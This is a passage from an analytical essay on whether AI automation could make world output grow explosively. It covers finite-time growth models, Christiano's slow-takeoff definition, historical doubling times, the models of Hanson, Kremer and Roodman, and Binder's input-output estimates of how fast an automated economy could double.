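Starting with the level of output makes clear what a forecast implies, though it cannot show whether a tenfold increase is plausible. Someone who predicts growth of 15% a year for 15 years is predicting an economy about eight times as large, and can then ask what the extra output would consist of and who would buy it.

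### Doublings that keep shortening

All the paths so far end with a constant growth rate. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek distinguish such a permanent rise in the growth rate from two kinds of "growth explosion". In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date.

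A simple series of doublings produces the second kind. Suppose the first doubling takes 7 years, the next 3.5, the next 1.75, and so on, each taking half as long as the last. At the end of every doubling, the time left until year 14 equals the length of the doubling just completed. The next doubling uses up half of that time, so the total approaches 14 years without ever passing it:

7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 7 / (1 − ½) = 14

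A smooth curve through these points puts output after t years at 14 / (14 − t) times its starting level. Output is 8 times its starting level after 12.25 years. It reaches 1,024 times that level five days before the end of year 14, and 32,768 times that level with less than four hours left. At t = 14 the formula divides by zero, and for later dates it gives negative output.

Output would still become infinite in a finite time if doublings shortened more slowly than this. If the first doubling takes 7 years and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, the same sum gives 7 / (1 − 0.9), or 70 years. Any fixed percentage below 100 leads to a finite date. Ordinary exponential growth also passes every limit eventually, but the growth economist Robert Solow joked that it was quite another thing for a quantity to pass "any stated bound before Christmas". Growth with shortening doublings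 of this kind is much stranger because it passes every limit before a fixed date.

Growth can keep speeding up forever without output ever becoming infinite. Suppose the first doubling takes 7 years, the second 7/2, the third 7/3 and so on. Each doubling is shorter than the last, but the total time they take has no limit. The first 15 doublings take about 23 years, the first 100 take 36 and the first 1,000 take 52.

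Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general test. He writes the speed at which a quantity A grows as a function f(A) of its present size. A small increase dA then takes dA / f(A) years, and the time needed to grow from A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

The halving series corresponds to growth proportional to A², for which the integral is finite. If growth is proportional to A log A, the integral is infinite, and A grows faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a fixed date. Ord writes about the capability of AI systems, but the same mathematics applies to output. He notes that economists usually assume growth proportional to A^r, which reaches infinity in finite time for any r above 1. This formula rules out growth that accelerates forever without reaching infinity. So even if growth really is accelerating, the predicted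 infinity may come from a convenient choice of formula.

### What an infinite prediction says about the model

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A model that reaches infinity must stop matching reality at some earlier point, but the infinity does not show when that will happen or how large the economy will be by then.

The best-known example is a population prediction, *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. In its equation, population doubles each time the time left before a final date roughly halves, as output does in the halving series. The fitted date was late 2026, give or take five and a half years. According to *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), von Foerster and his colleagues chose the exact day, Friday, November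 13, as a joke because it was his birthday.

World population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) points out that, on the curve from von Foerster and his colleagues, it would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The curve stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, but then its errors grew quickly. It gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

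Ord argues that a model of this kind can still be useful if it describes a large part of the growth before it fails. That is reasonable, but the population curve had fitted nearly two thousand years of data and still began to fail before population had doubled once after publication.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied a similar equation, with random shocks, to world output since 10,000 BCE. Without the shocks, his estimates imply that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. With them, his median date for infinite output is 2047. Roodman reads this result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and that output could rise enormously or collapse, not as a forecast of infinite output. In one version of his model, the growing economy uses up its natural resources and output plunges.

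Delays are one reason real growth cannot follow these equations to the end. In the halving series, the 21st doubling takes three and a half minutes. No one can build a factory or teach people to use a new machine in that time. Ord calls the time needed to go once around a feedback loop its generation time. In AI research, this is the time it takes an AI system to help build a better one. Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time falls toward zero. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a model of AI research, any fixed delay before improvements take effect prevents growth from reaching infinity by a fixed date.

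Growth can still be very fast when a minimum doubling time keeps output finite. Suppose the doublings take 7, 3.5 and 1.75 years, and then one year each because new factories cannot come into use any faster. After twenty years, output would be about 1,700 times its starting level. Limits on energy and materials could stop growth well before that, so a plan for such a future needs some estimate of the shortest possible doubling time and how long it could last.

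### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

Researchers who study the risks of AI use "takeoff" to mean AI's rise from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow, rather than fast, if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected the same pattern at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

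A slow takeoff in this sense can still be very fast. The halving series counts as slow even though output reaches infinity in 14 years, because on the smooth curve output doubles between years 6 and 10, and the first one-year doubling begins in year 12. Any series in which each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before also counts as slow if that fraction is at least a quarter. The definition only requires an intermediate stage that people could notice in the growth figures. In the halving series, they would have only two years to respond between the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling.

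Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, objected that the definition does not fit the future he expects. In his main scenario, growth stays at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Neither doubling would happen, so growth figures would provide no warning.

The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises a different objection. AI could improve steadily for years while its share of the economy was too small to affect total output. Once that share was large, output might rise sharply, so a gradual change in the technology would count as a fast takeoff.

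Christiano replied with an example in which AI and human workers are perfect substitutes, so total output is the sum of what each produces. If human output is 100 and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years earlier, AI output was just over 1, so the total had already almost doubled, from 101 to 200. Even modest growth in human output would complete that doubling, which makes the takeoff slow. But if AI output grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only 12.5. By then, total output has risen by just 12.5% over the previous four years, not counting any growth in human output, so the takeoff is fast.

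The result therefore depends on how fast AI output grows while it is still a small part of the economy, and on whether AI and people produce more together than they would separately. Christiano thought they would, which would make AI valuable earlier and a slow takeoff more likely. One commenter thought the effect was small enough to ignore. Although Christiano expected this effect, he raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with most of that probability on cases close to the boundary with a slow takeoff.

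Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have been similarly divided. By September 2025, 45 people had answered *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), putting the chance at 61%. The forecast on a related question, whether any four-year doubling would happen before 2050, was 43%.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied Christiano's test to the past, using longer intervals. It looked for doublings of world output that took less than a quarter as long as any earlier doubling. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The estimates for those periods are sparse, but no later doubling was as abrupt, including those of the Industrial Revolution.

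## Doubling times in economic history

World output has never doubled in less than about 14 years. The fastest doubling in the long series that Roodman compiled was from 1959 to 1973. A seven-year doubling would be twice as fast.

The table divides his series into successive doublings, counting back from 2019. The dates before 1950 are interpolations between his estimates, and the earliest are very rough.

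| World output doubled between | Years taken |
|---|---|
| 4700 and 3400 BCE | 1,300 |
| 3400 and 2400 BCE | 1,000 |
| 2400 and 1330 BCE | 1,060 |
| 1330 and 670 BCE | 660 |
| 670 and 150 BCE | 520 |
| 150 BCE and 1060 CE | 1,200 |
| 1060 and 1520 | 460 |
| 1520 and 1770 | 250 |
| 1770 and 1871 | 100 |
| 1871 and 1904 | 33 |
| 1904 and 1936 | 32 |
| 1936 and 1962 | 26 |
| 1962 and 1977 | 15 |
| 1977 and 2000 | 23 |
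| 2000 and 2019 | 19 |

Before the first of these doublings, output took more than 5,000 years to grow by about 40%. Doublings have since become far shorter, but not steadily. The doubling that spans the fall of Rome took more than twice as long as the one before it, and the two most recent both took longer than the one that ended in 1977.

### How weak the early figures are

Nobody measured world output before modern times. Roodman assumes that people lived at subsistence in 10,000 BCE. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated incomes for a few later dates, and Roodman assumes that income per person rose and fell with population between them. This assumption implies that incomes fell after the Black Death, although historians think that survivors in Europe became richer. The output estimates for years before 1500 therefore mostly reflect population.

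The population figures are also uncertain. Roodman uses error ranges of 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Errors of that size can greatly change the doubling time. In his series, output doubled about every 830 years between the years 1 and 1500. If output in the year 1 was 50% higher than his figure, the doubling time was about 1,230 years. If it was a third lower, the doubling time was about 630 years.

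Comparing different series does little to guard against errors, because they share sources. Maddison drew heavily on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for all his estimates before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Roodman uses the same atlas. McEvedy and Jones half-jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

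### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson sees this history as a few long periods of ordinary exponential growth, each much faster than the last. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, started from the world output series of DeLong (1998) and replaced its oldest population figures with newer ones. He assumed that hunting, farming and industry each grew at a constant rate from small beginnings, until the faster mode outweighed the slower one. If the old mode alone would produce x and the new one y, total output is

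(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two outputs simply add up. A higher a makes the switch sharper, and an a near zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting a was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labor, while farming and industry helped each other grow.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed relative to the mode before |
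|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | – |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

Hanson expected the economy's doubling time to approach 6.3 years over a long transition. He estimated that it was roughly 15 years when he wrote. By his account it should have fallen since then, but the next doubling took 19 years.

He then asked what another change of mode would bring. He counted the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, as an earlier mode, which gave him three past jumps in growth rate. If the next jump matched one of them, output would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hunting had lasted for 8.9 doublings of output and farming for 7.6. If the current mode lasted for as many doublings as one of these, the next would have been due in 1976 or 1996. He thought it might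 arrive within a century.

The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is misleadingly narrow. Hanson also tried adding up four exponential curves, which fitted nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8% rather than 1.7%. In that version, industry doubles every 15 years, and the next mode could double in about three weeks to four years. Three jumps, one of them in the size of animal brains, are also very little evidence about a fourth.

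Hanson's account suggests that a new mode of growth should exist on a small scale, already growing at its own rate, long before it affects total output. His tentative example is science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output still took about a century to double.

### Kremer's model: more people, more ideas

A single process could also have produced the whole acceleration. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of one from two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus: technology limits how many people the land can feed. With the amount of land fixed, output is

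Y = A p^α

where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is less than 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is then A p^(α − 1). Population grows when this is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below, so better technology leads to more people rather than richer ones. Holding output per person constant means that population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology.

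Kremer's other assumption is that every person has the same chance of inventing something. One person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else, so twice as many people make technology improve twice as fast. If g is research productivity per person, technology grows at the rate g p. Putting the two assumptions together gives

population growth rate = g p / (1 − α)

Each time population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes about half as long. Output grows at the same rate as population because output per person stays constant. The doubling times form the halving series from the previous section, so population and output reach infinity by a fixed date.

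Kremer compared the equation with population estimates from one million BCE to 1990. The population growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. Random errors in the data would tend to hide this pattern, because if an estimate for one date is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, and small populations appear to grow quickly.

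Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from each other. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of land area. That order had a 1 in 24 chance of arising at random. The Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools. But when Kremer set the model to match the Old World's population density, it predicted only 0.06 people per square kilometer in the Americas, against an estimated 0.36. The comparison provides only modest support for the model because it covers just four regions, which also differed in soil and climate.

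### Roodman's version

Roodman applied the same idea to output and let the data determine how strongly growth depends on size. Leaving out random shocks, his equation is

growth rate of output = s Y^B + δ

where s reflects how much output people reinvest and how productive that is, and δ is the rate at which technology and other inputs decay. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, it accelerates as in Kremer's model. Any value above 0 gives faster-than-exponential growth.

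Roodman's preferred estimate of B, based on data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, is 0.55. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found a similar range, 0.5 to 0.75, in DeLong's series. For population alone, Roodman estimates 0.56, about half Kremer's figure. Roodman's paper appeared on a preprint server only in May 2026, but it is dated June 2020 and has no data from the pandemic or later.

Roodman's main advance on Kremer's work is his treatment of chance. Kremer added a separate random error to each period's growth. In Roodman's model, shocks arrive continuously and affect all later growth, so an early plague or invention can shift the whole path by centuries. This lets him calculate that, starting from output in 2019, the chance that growth never goes to infinity is 1 in 10^69, though this figure holds only if the equation is right.

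Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047. It ranges from 2041 to 2073 depending on whether he includes data from before 10,000 BCE and how much of the annual data since 1950 he uses. Raising or lowering all the early figures by their error ranges moves the date only to 2043 or 2050. This is a weak test of the early data because he shifted every figure in the same direction.

The model fits poorly where the data are best. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of its simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also well above what earlier data implied, while every figure since 1990 has been lower than expected. At 2019's level of output, the fitted equation gives growth of about 7% a year, which would double output in ten years. Actual growth in the 2010s was about half that rate.

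### Can the data tell the two accounts apart?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who studies the risks of AI, accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he found almost nothing to show that this continued an older trend, and he thinks a single change from one kind of economy to another explains the evidence at least as well as such a trend does.

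Garfinkel objects mainly to the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Archaeological estimates, which he considers better grounded, are weak evidence against steady acceleration. When he fitted an equation like Roodman's to population figures up to 1700, the plausible values of B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth. He also thinks Kremer gives invention too much credit, because farming populations could grow for a long time by clearing land and spreading existing crops and animals.

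Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether it is above 0. He also argued that nobody can say which account fits better without stating the size and persistence of the random errors, which most writers on the subject had not done. But he accepted that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, since his own model had failed to predict the Industrial Revolution.

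In a reply to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. He pointed out that dropping them also removes some of the best evidence against continuous acceleration, because growth in that period was slower than the accelerating curve implies. He added that three exponential curves have more adjustable numbers than one accelerating curve, so they should fit better even if they are wrong.

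Garfinkel is right about the early data, and a few more ancient population estimates would probably not settle the argument. But the choice among the three accounts matters less than it seems for judging whether growth could speed up again. As Roodman noted, Hanson's separate modes also lead to much faster growth if the pattern continues. Garfinkel's single transition gives the least reason to expect another acceleration. All three accounts need an explanation for why growth has not sped up in the past half century, a period with good data.

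### Why doublings stopped getting shorter

Population and output per person both contributed to the slowdown. From 1959 to 1973, world output grew at a continuous rate of 5.0% a year, with 1.9 points from population and 3.0 from output per person. From 2000 to 2019, it grew by 3.6% a year, with 1.2 points from population and 2.5 from output per person. Slower population growth accounts for a little over half the decline.

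In Kremer's basic model, people turn any extra output into more children. That stopped happening as incomes rose. Average births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, and world population growth has halved since its peak of 2.1% in 1968. Kremer anticipated this in a fuller version of his model, in which population takes time to respond to better technology, so faster invention gradually raises incomes, and beyond some level richer parents have fewer children.

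New ideas have also become harder to find. The growth economist Charles Jones changed Kremer's equation for technology so that its growth rate is

g p / A^(1 − φ)

If φ is below 1, each advance makes the next one harder in percentage terms. The growth rate can stay constant only if A^(1 − φ) grows as fast as p. When the number of researchers grows at a rate n, technology therefore grows at n / (1 − φ). Having more researchers no longer makes growth permanently faster, and their number has to keep rising just to keep growth steady. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that 1 − φ is about 3.1 for the United States, so research effort must grow by about 3% a year for technology to improve by 1% a year.

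Ideas becoming harder to find would not have ended the acceleration on its own. Roodman shows that growth can still speed up if a larger economy also produces more people, more machines and more research. In his example, φ would have to be far lower than Bloom's estimates imply to prevent this. The falling birth rate matters so much because it broke the link between more output and more people. Machines that could do researchers' work might restore that link, which is why some economists take AI seriously as a cause of faster growth.

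In the richest countries, output per person has grown slowly but remarkably steadily. These countries are at the technological frontier, where they already use the best available methods and can improve mainly by inventing new ones. American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, doubling about every 41 years. In Roodman's figures for France, which he uses to represent the frontier, growth since 1870 also averages 1.7%. Economists often quote 2%, which fits the period after the Second World War better. *Secular bipolar growth rate of the real US GDP per capita* (2016) gives 2% for 1950 to 2015 and about 1.6% over the longer run.

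This steady growth is an average of fast and slow spells. The same study found that half of short-run American growth rates were below 1.3%, while the other half averaged 3.3%. The steady average also has no simple explanation. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching fall in growth per person. Countries have so far put a growing share of their workers into research, which may have offset the slower population growth, but that share cannot rise forever.

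### Seven- and ten-year doublings in East Asia

Japan, South Korea and China each doubled their output several times in a row, taking ten years or less each time. The figures below are rounded averages from national accounts, and some economists think China's official figures are too high.

| Economy | Fast period | Annual growth | Doubling time (years) | Later growth | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
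| Japan | 1950s to 1973 | Just over 9% | Just under 8 | About 1% since 1990 | About 70 |
| South Korea | Early 1960s to mid-1990s | Over 8% | 9 or less | About 2% in recent years | About 35 |
| China | 1978 to about 2010 | Nearly 10% | About 7.5 | 4.5% forecast for 2026 | 15.7 |

All three started far behind the frontier and could adopt methods that other countries had spent a century or more inventing. Kremer makes the same point about Belgium, which is rich because it has the skills and institutions to use technology from around the world, not because Belgians invented most of it. Copying a steel mill still takes engineers, savings and a government that allows it, which is why many poor countries have not caught up.

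The size of the gap limits how long such growth can last. Suppose a country starts with one eighth of the frontier's output per person and closes the gap in 30 years. Its output per person has to double three more times than the frontier's in that period, so its continuous growth rate has to be 6.9 percentage points a year higher. If the frontier grows at 1.7%, the country's output per person grows at 8.6% and doubles every eight years. Once the gap is closed, growth falls to 1.7% and the next doubling takes 41 years.

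Real slowdowns are more gradual and often begin before a country has caught up. Countries copy the easiest methods first. Moving a farm worker into a factory raises output sharply, but each worker can make that move only once. A country's first highways and power stations also add more to output than later ones, and a falling birth rate eventually shrinks the workforce.

France went through a milder version. Its output per person doubled in about 18 years after 1950, while the country rebuilt and adopted American methods. By 2019, output per person still had not doubled from its 1973 level.

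The East Asian cases show that a large country can build factories, housing and power stations fast enough to double its output every seven to ten years for decades. They are weaker evidence that the whole world could do so. Japan, South Korea and China could buy advanced machinery and fuel abroad and sell their products to richer customers, but the world as a whole has no richer economy to copy or trade with. Poorer countries can still raise world growth by catching up. Once they have caught up, doublings this fast would require the leading economies to advance several times faster than they have at any time since 1820.

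## How fast an automated economy could reproduce itself

The leading economies can't grow by copying more advanced ones, but they could still grow much faster if machines replaced human workers, because a country can build machines far more quickly than it can raise and train people. The limit on growth would then be how fast factories, mines and power plants can build more of themselves.

### Capital that makes capital

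Capital here means machines, buildings and other lasting equipment. Suppose each dollar of capital produces p dollars' worth of goods a year, the owners turn a share s of those goods into new capital, and a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out. Capital then grows at the continuous rate

s p − δ

If p, the annual output per unit of capital, is 0.5 and a tenth of the capital wears out each year, reinvesting all output gives a growth rate of 0.4 per year and a doubling time of 1.7 years. Reinvesting only 40% of output gives a growth rate of 0.1 per year and a doubling time of seven years.

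Today, each dollar of capital produces less as capital accumulates, because there are only so many people to run the machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse put capital's share of all income at about a quarter. In a standard growth model, that share means doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 19%, so output per dollar of capital falls by 40%. If robots and computers could do all the work, doubling capital would also double the workforce, and output per dollar of capital would stay the same.

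MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of automated factories that can each build a copy of themselves in two years. If three quarters of the factories make new factories and the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every 2.5 years. The doubling time depends heavily on the share of factories that make new ones.

| Share of factories making factories | Growth factor over two years | Doubling time (years) |
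|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 75% | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 2 | 2.0 |

The two-year copying time comes from the lead times of new power plants and high-tech factories, which MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate at one to three years without permit delays. If copying took three years, the doubling time at a 75% share would be 3.7 years.

No real factory can copy itself. A car plant buys its steel, electricity and robots from other companies, which have their own suppliers. Estimating how fast the whole system could grow requires tracing these purchases through every industry.

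### Binder's calculation

In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated how fast an automated US economy could reproduce itself. He started from the government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For example, the column for aircraft manufacturing gives the aluminum, electricity and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aircraft. He used 398 sectors from the 2017 tables and added data on the equipment and buildings each industry uses and how fast they wear out. He also included public roads, water systems and power plants, since private industry depends on them.

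Suppose that nobody consumes anything and there is no foreign trade. Each good then has three possible uses. Other industries use it up as an ingredient, it replaces worn-out capital, or it becomes new capital. If x is the list of every sector's yearly output and all sectors grow at the same continuous rate λ, then

x = A x + D x + λ B x

Here A is the table of inputs per dollar of output, D is the table of replacements for worn-out capital, and B is the capital each sector needs per dollar of yearly output.

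An economy with only two sectors, steel and machines, shows how this works. Making $1 of either product a year takes $1 of installed machines, and making $1 of machines also takes 50 cents of steel. Nothing wears out. To make $100 of machines a year, the economy therefore needs $50 of steel a year and $150 of installed machines. The new machines add two thirds to that stock each year, so λ is 0.67 and the economy doubles in just over a year. It can keep growing at this rate only if it makes $2 of machines for every $1 of steel. If it makes more steel, some goes to waste, and if it makes less, the machine makers run short.

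Mathematicians call a growth rate that solves such an equation an eigenvalue, and the matching mix of outputs an eigenvector. The principle is the same with 398 sectors, but a computer has to find them. Only one mix lets every sector grow at the same rate, and that rate, the maximum reinvestment growth rate, is the fastest the economy can sustain. Economists call it the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* explains that, in his version of the problem, the economy can grow by a given factor only if it makes at least that many times as much of every good as it uses up. A shortage of one good can therefore limit the growth of all the others.

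Binder first calculated a growth rate of 0.61 per year, or a doubling time of 1.1 years, assuming that labor is free and plants run as they do now. He then added the costs that full automation would not remove.

Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. Working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. He also uses Joe Carlsmith's estimate that computing at a quadrillion operations a second is probably enough to match a human brain. By that estimate, a server costing about $425,000, including its share of a data center, could replace about 130 workers.

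Next, Binder doubles the capital needed for mining and drilling, to allow for poorer ores and the cost of replacing fossil fuels. He also assumes that new equipment takes an average of one month to come into use and new buildings six months. Finally, he lets people consume part of the output.

The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in years. "Emergency use" means every plant runs day and night, as in a war, with pauses for maintenance.

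| Costs included (each row adds to those above) | Plants run as now | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, labor is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Harder mining and drilling | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays before capital comes into use | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

If plants run at emergency levels, output doubles in 1.2 years when people reinvest everything (about 80% annual growth) and in 2.2 years when they consume part of it (about 38%). If plants run as they do now, annual growth in the last row is 26%, slightly below the usual threshold for explosive growth. Binder got similar results with cruder data for other rich countries.

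These figures are limits on physical growth under specific conditions, not forecasts. The 1.2-year doubling time applies to an economy that has automated all its work, shifted to the fastest-growing mix of industries and stopped consuming, but still uses 2017 production methods. Better methods could make it grow faster. Vasco Grilo, who reposted a podcast interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*), commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is.

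Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation will not happen, which he calls a claim about technology rather than economics. But how much people save is an economic question, and in his table it makes the difference between 1.2 and 2.2 years.

The figures also measure physical output rather than GDP. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026), a shorter article for general readers, does not convert one into the other, because full automation would change prices so much. If machines and materials became very cheap while human services stayed expensive, real GDP could grow much more slowly than the output of steel or electricity, as in the example of computing and nursing.

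### The first doubling takes longest

The American economy's mix of output is far from the one that would grow fastest. Construction would have to rise from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. A country that makes few machines can't suddenly build thousands of new factories, because it first has to use the machines it has to make more machines.

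*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* (Binder, 2026) begins with a simple case in which investors put a fixed share of today's output into a fully automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, and in about twelve years if they invest 0.1%. The difference is that small because the automated sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output.

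His fuller model has 71 sectors. A computer program chooses how much each should invest while keeping consumption at or above today's level. The best plan over a long period is to move to the fastest-growing mix first and switch to the goods people want only near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip also does best to detour to a highway.

Binder measures progress mainly by the output of utilities, which is mostly electricity. Everything else needs energy, and power plants need so much capital that utilities are the slowest of the important sectors to expand. The table gives his results for plants at emergency use.

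| Highest share of output invested | Average delay before capital comes into use | First doubling of utilities (years) | Second doubling (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 | More than 3.3 |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. The second would take about half as long because the economy would already have far more of the industries that make machines and materials. Investing more than about 70% of output would hardly speed up growth, since machine makers and builders couldn't expand any faster.

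Other sectors double at very different times, so there is no single date on which the whole economy doubles. Machinery and basic metals take only months to double because they start so small, and construction takes somewhat longer. If consumption stays at today's level, the supply of household goods doesn't double in this period. Four years after full automation, a machine-tool company might be many times its original size, while the power grid had only just doubled and families were living much as before.

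Tearing down offices and shops for their materials would save a few months at most. People still use most of the country's $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for making machines.

The timetable starts on the day machines can do everything, with industry already good at building automated factories. The first such factories would probably take longer to build. But the economy might have shifted toward machinery and data centers well before then, which would shorten the first doubling. Binder did not try to estimate either effect.

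### How well the assumptions hold up

Binder's growth rate requires only the industries that make machines, materials, energy and buildings to run without people, so it does not depend on whether robots can replace singers or babysitters. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people.

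Twentyfold growth is only 4.3 doublings, and workers would need time to retrain, for example from coal mining to chip engineering. If the remaining tasks made up a fifth of the work, the limit would come after 2.3 doublings. Binder replies that people would probably have found out how to automate the last tasks by then.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes how an economy might automate gradually. In its model, production generates data, the data allow firms to automate more tasks, and new capital takes over those tasks. Data or capital alone produces only finite growth, but together they can make output infinite by a fixed date. As with other models that reach infinity, this cannot be literally true, but the model does show that fast growth doesn't require machines to suddenly become able to do everything.

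#### Chips

Some readers of Binder's first post expected computer chips to be the bottleneck, because chip factories are complicated and take a long time to build. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are only a small part of the capital required, and that industry could make up for long lead times by building more chip factories. He admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that the sectors in his analysis might be too broad to show a shortage.

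The admission matters because an input-output table gives average costs in dollars, so it can't show when an entire industry depends on one machine that hardly anyone can make. The price of computing is less of a worry. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time at emergency use rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years, before accounting for mining, delays and consumption. But a tenfold increase is a mild test, because the plausible range for the computing needed to match a brain spans a factor of 10,000.

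#### Ores and energy

Metals seem less likely than energy to stop growth early. The average grade of copper ore worldwide has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and halving the grade means digging up and crushing twice as much rock for each ton of copper. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would be mining ore with about 0.15% copper and would need 3.3 times as much mining capital per ton of copper. Below about 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy. Aluminum can replace copper in most wiring, and iron is plentiful at any size of economy he considers. He finds that poorer ores lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 during the first few doublings.

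Oil is a much bigger problem. Building four times today's capital, which is only two doublings, would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last far longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate. Binder therefore also used projected 2030 costs to calculate growth rates for an economy that runs entirely on electricity.

| Energy source, with plants at emergency use | Growth rate | Doubling time (years) |
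|---|---|---|
| Today's fossil fuels | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Nuclear power | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Solar power with four hours of battery storage | 0.45 | 1.5 |

None of these figures includes construction delays or consumption. The headline doubling times of 1.2 and 2.2 years assume much cheaper energy than the last two rows do. Applying Binder's allowance for consumption to the solar economy gives a doubling time of three years, before any delays. Four hours of storage would also not get a solar grid through the night. For an economy that avoids wrecking the climate, three years or a little more seems a better reading of his own figures than 2.2 years.

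Better technology could shorten the doubling time. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4*, designs a solar power system that could be copied quickly. Today's panels last for decades, which is of little value if the number of panels doubles every few months. Thin panels that last one year would take much less material. He estimates that such a system, including its factories and power lines, could double in ten days to a month. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and it covers only energy. Binder thinks that chips, robots and vehicles might then become the bottleneck.

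#### Construction times

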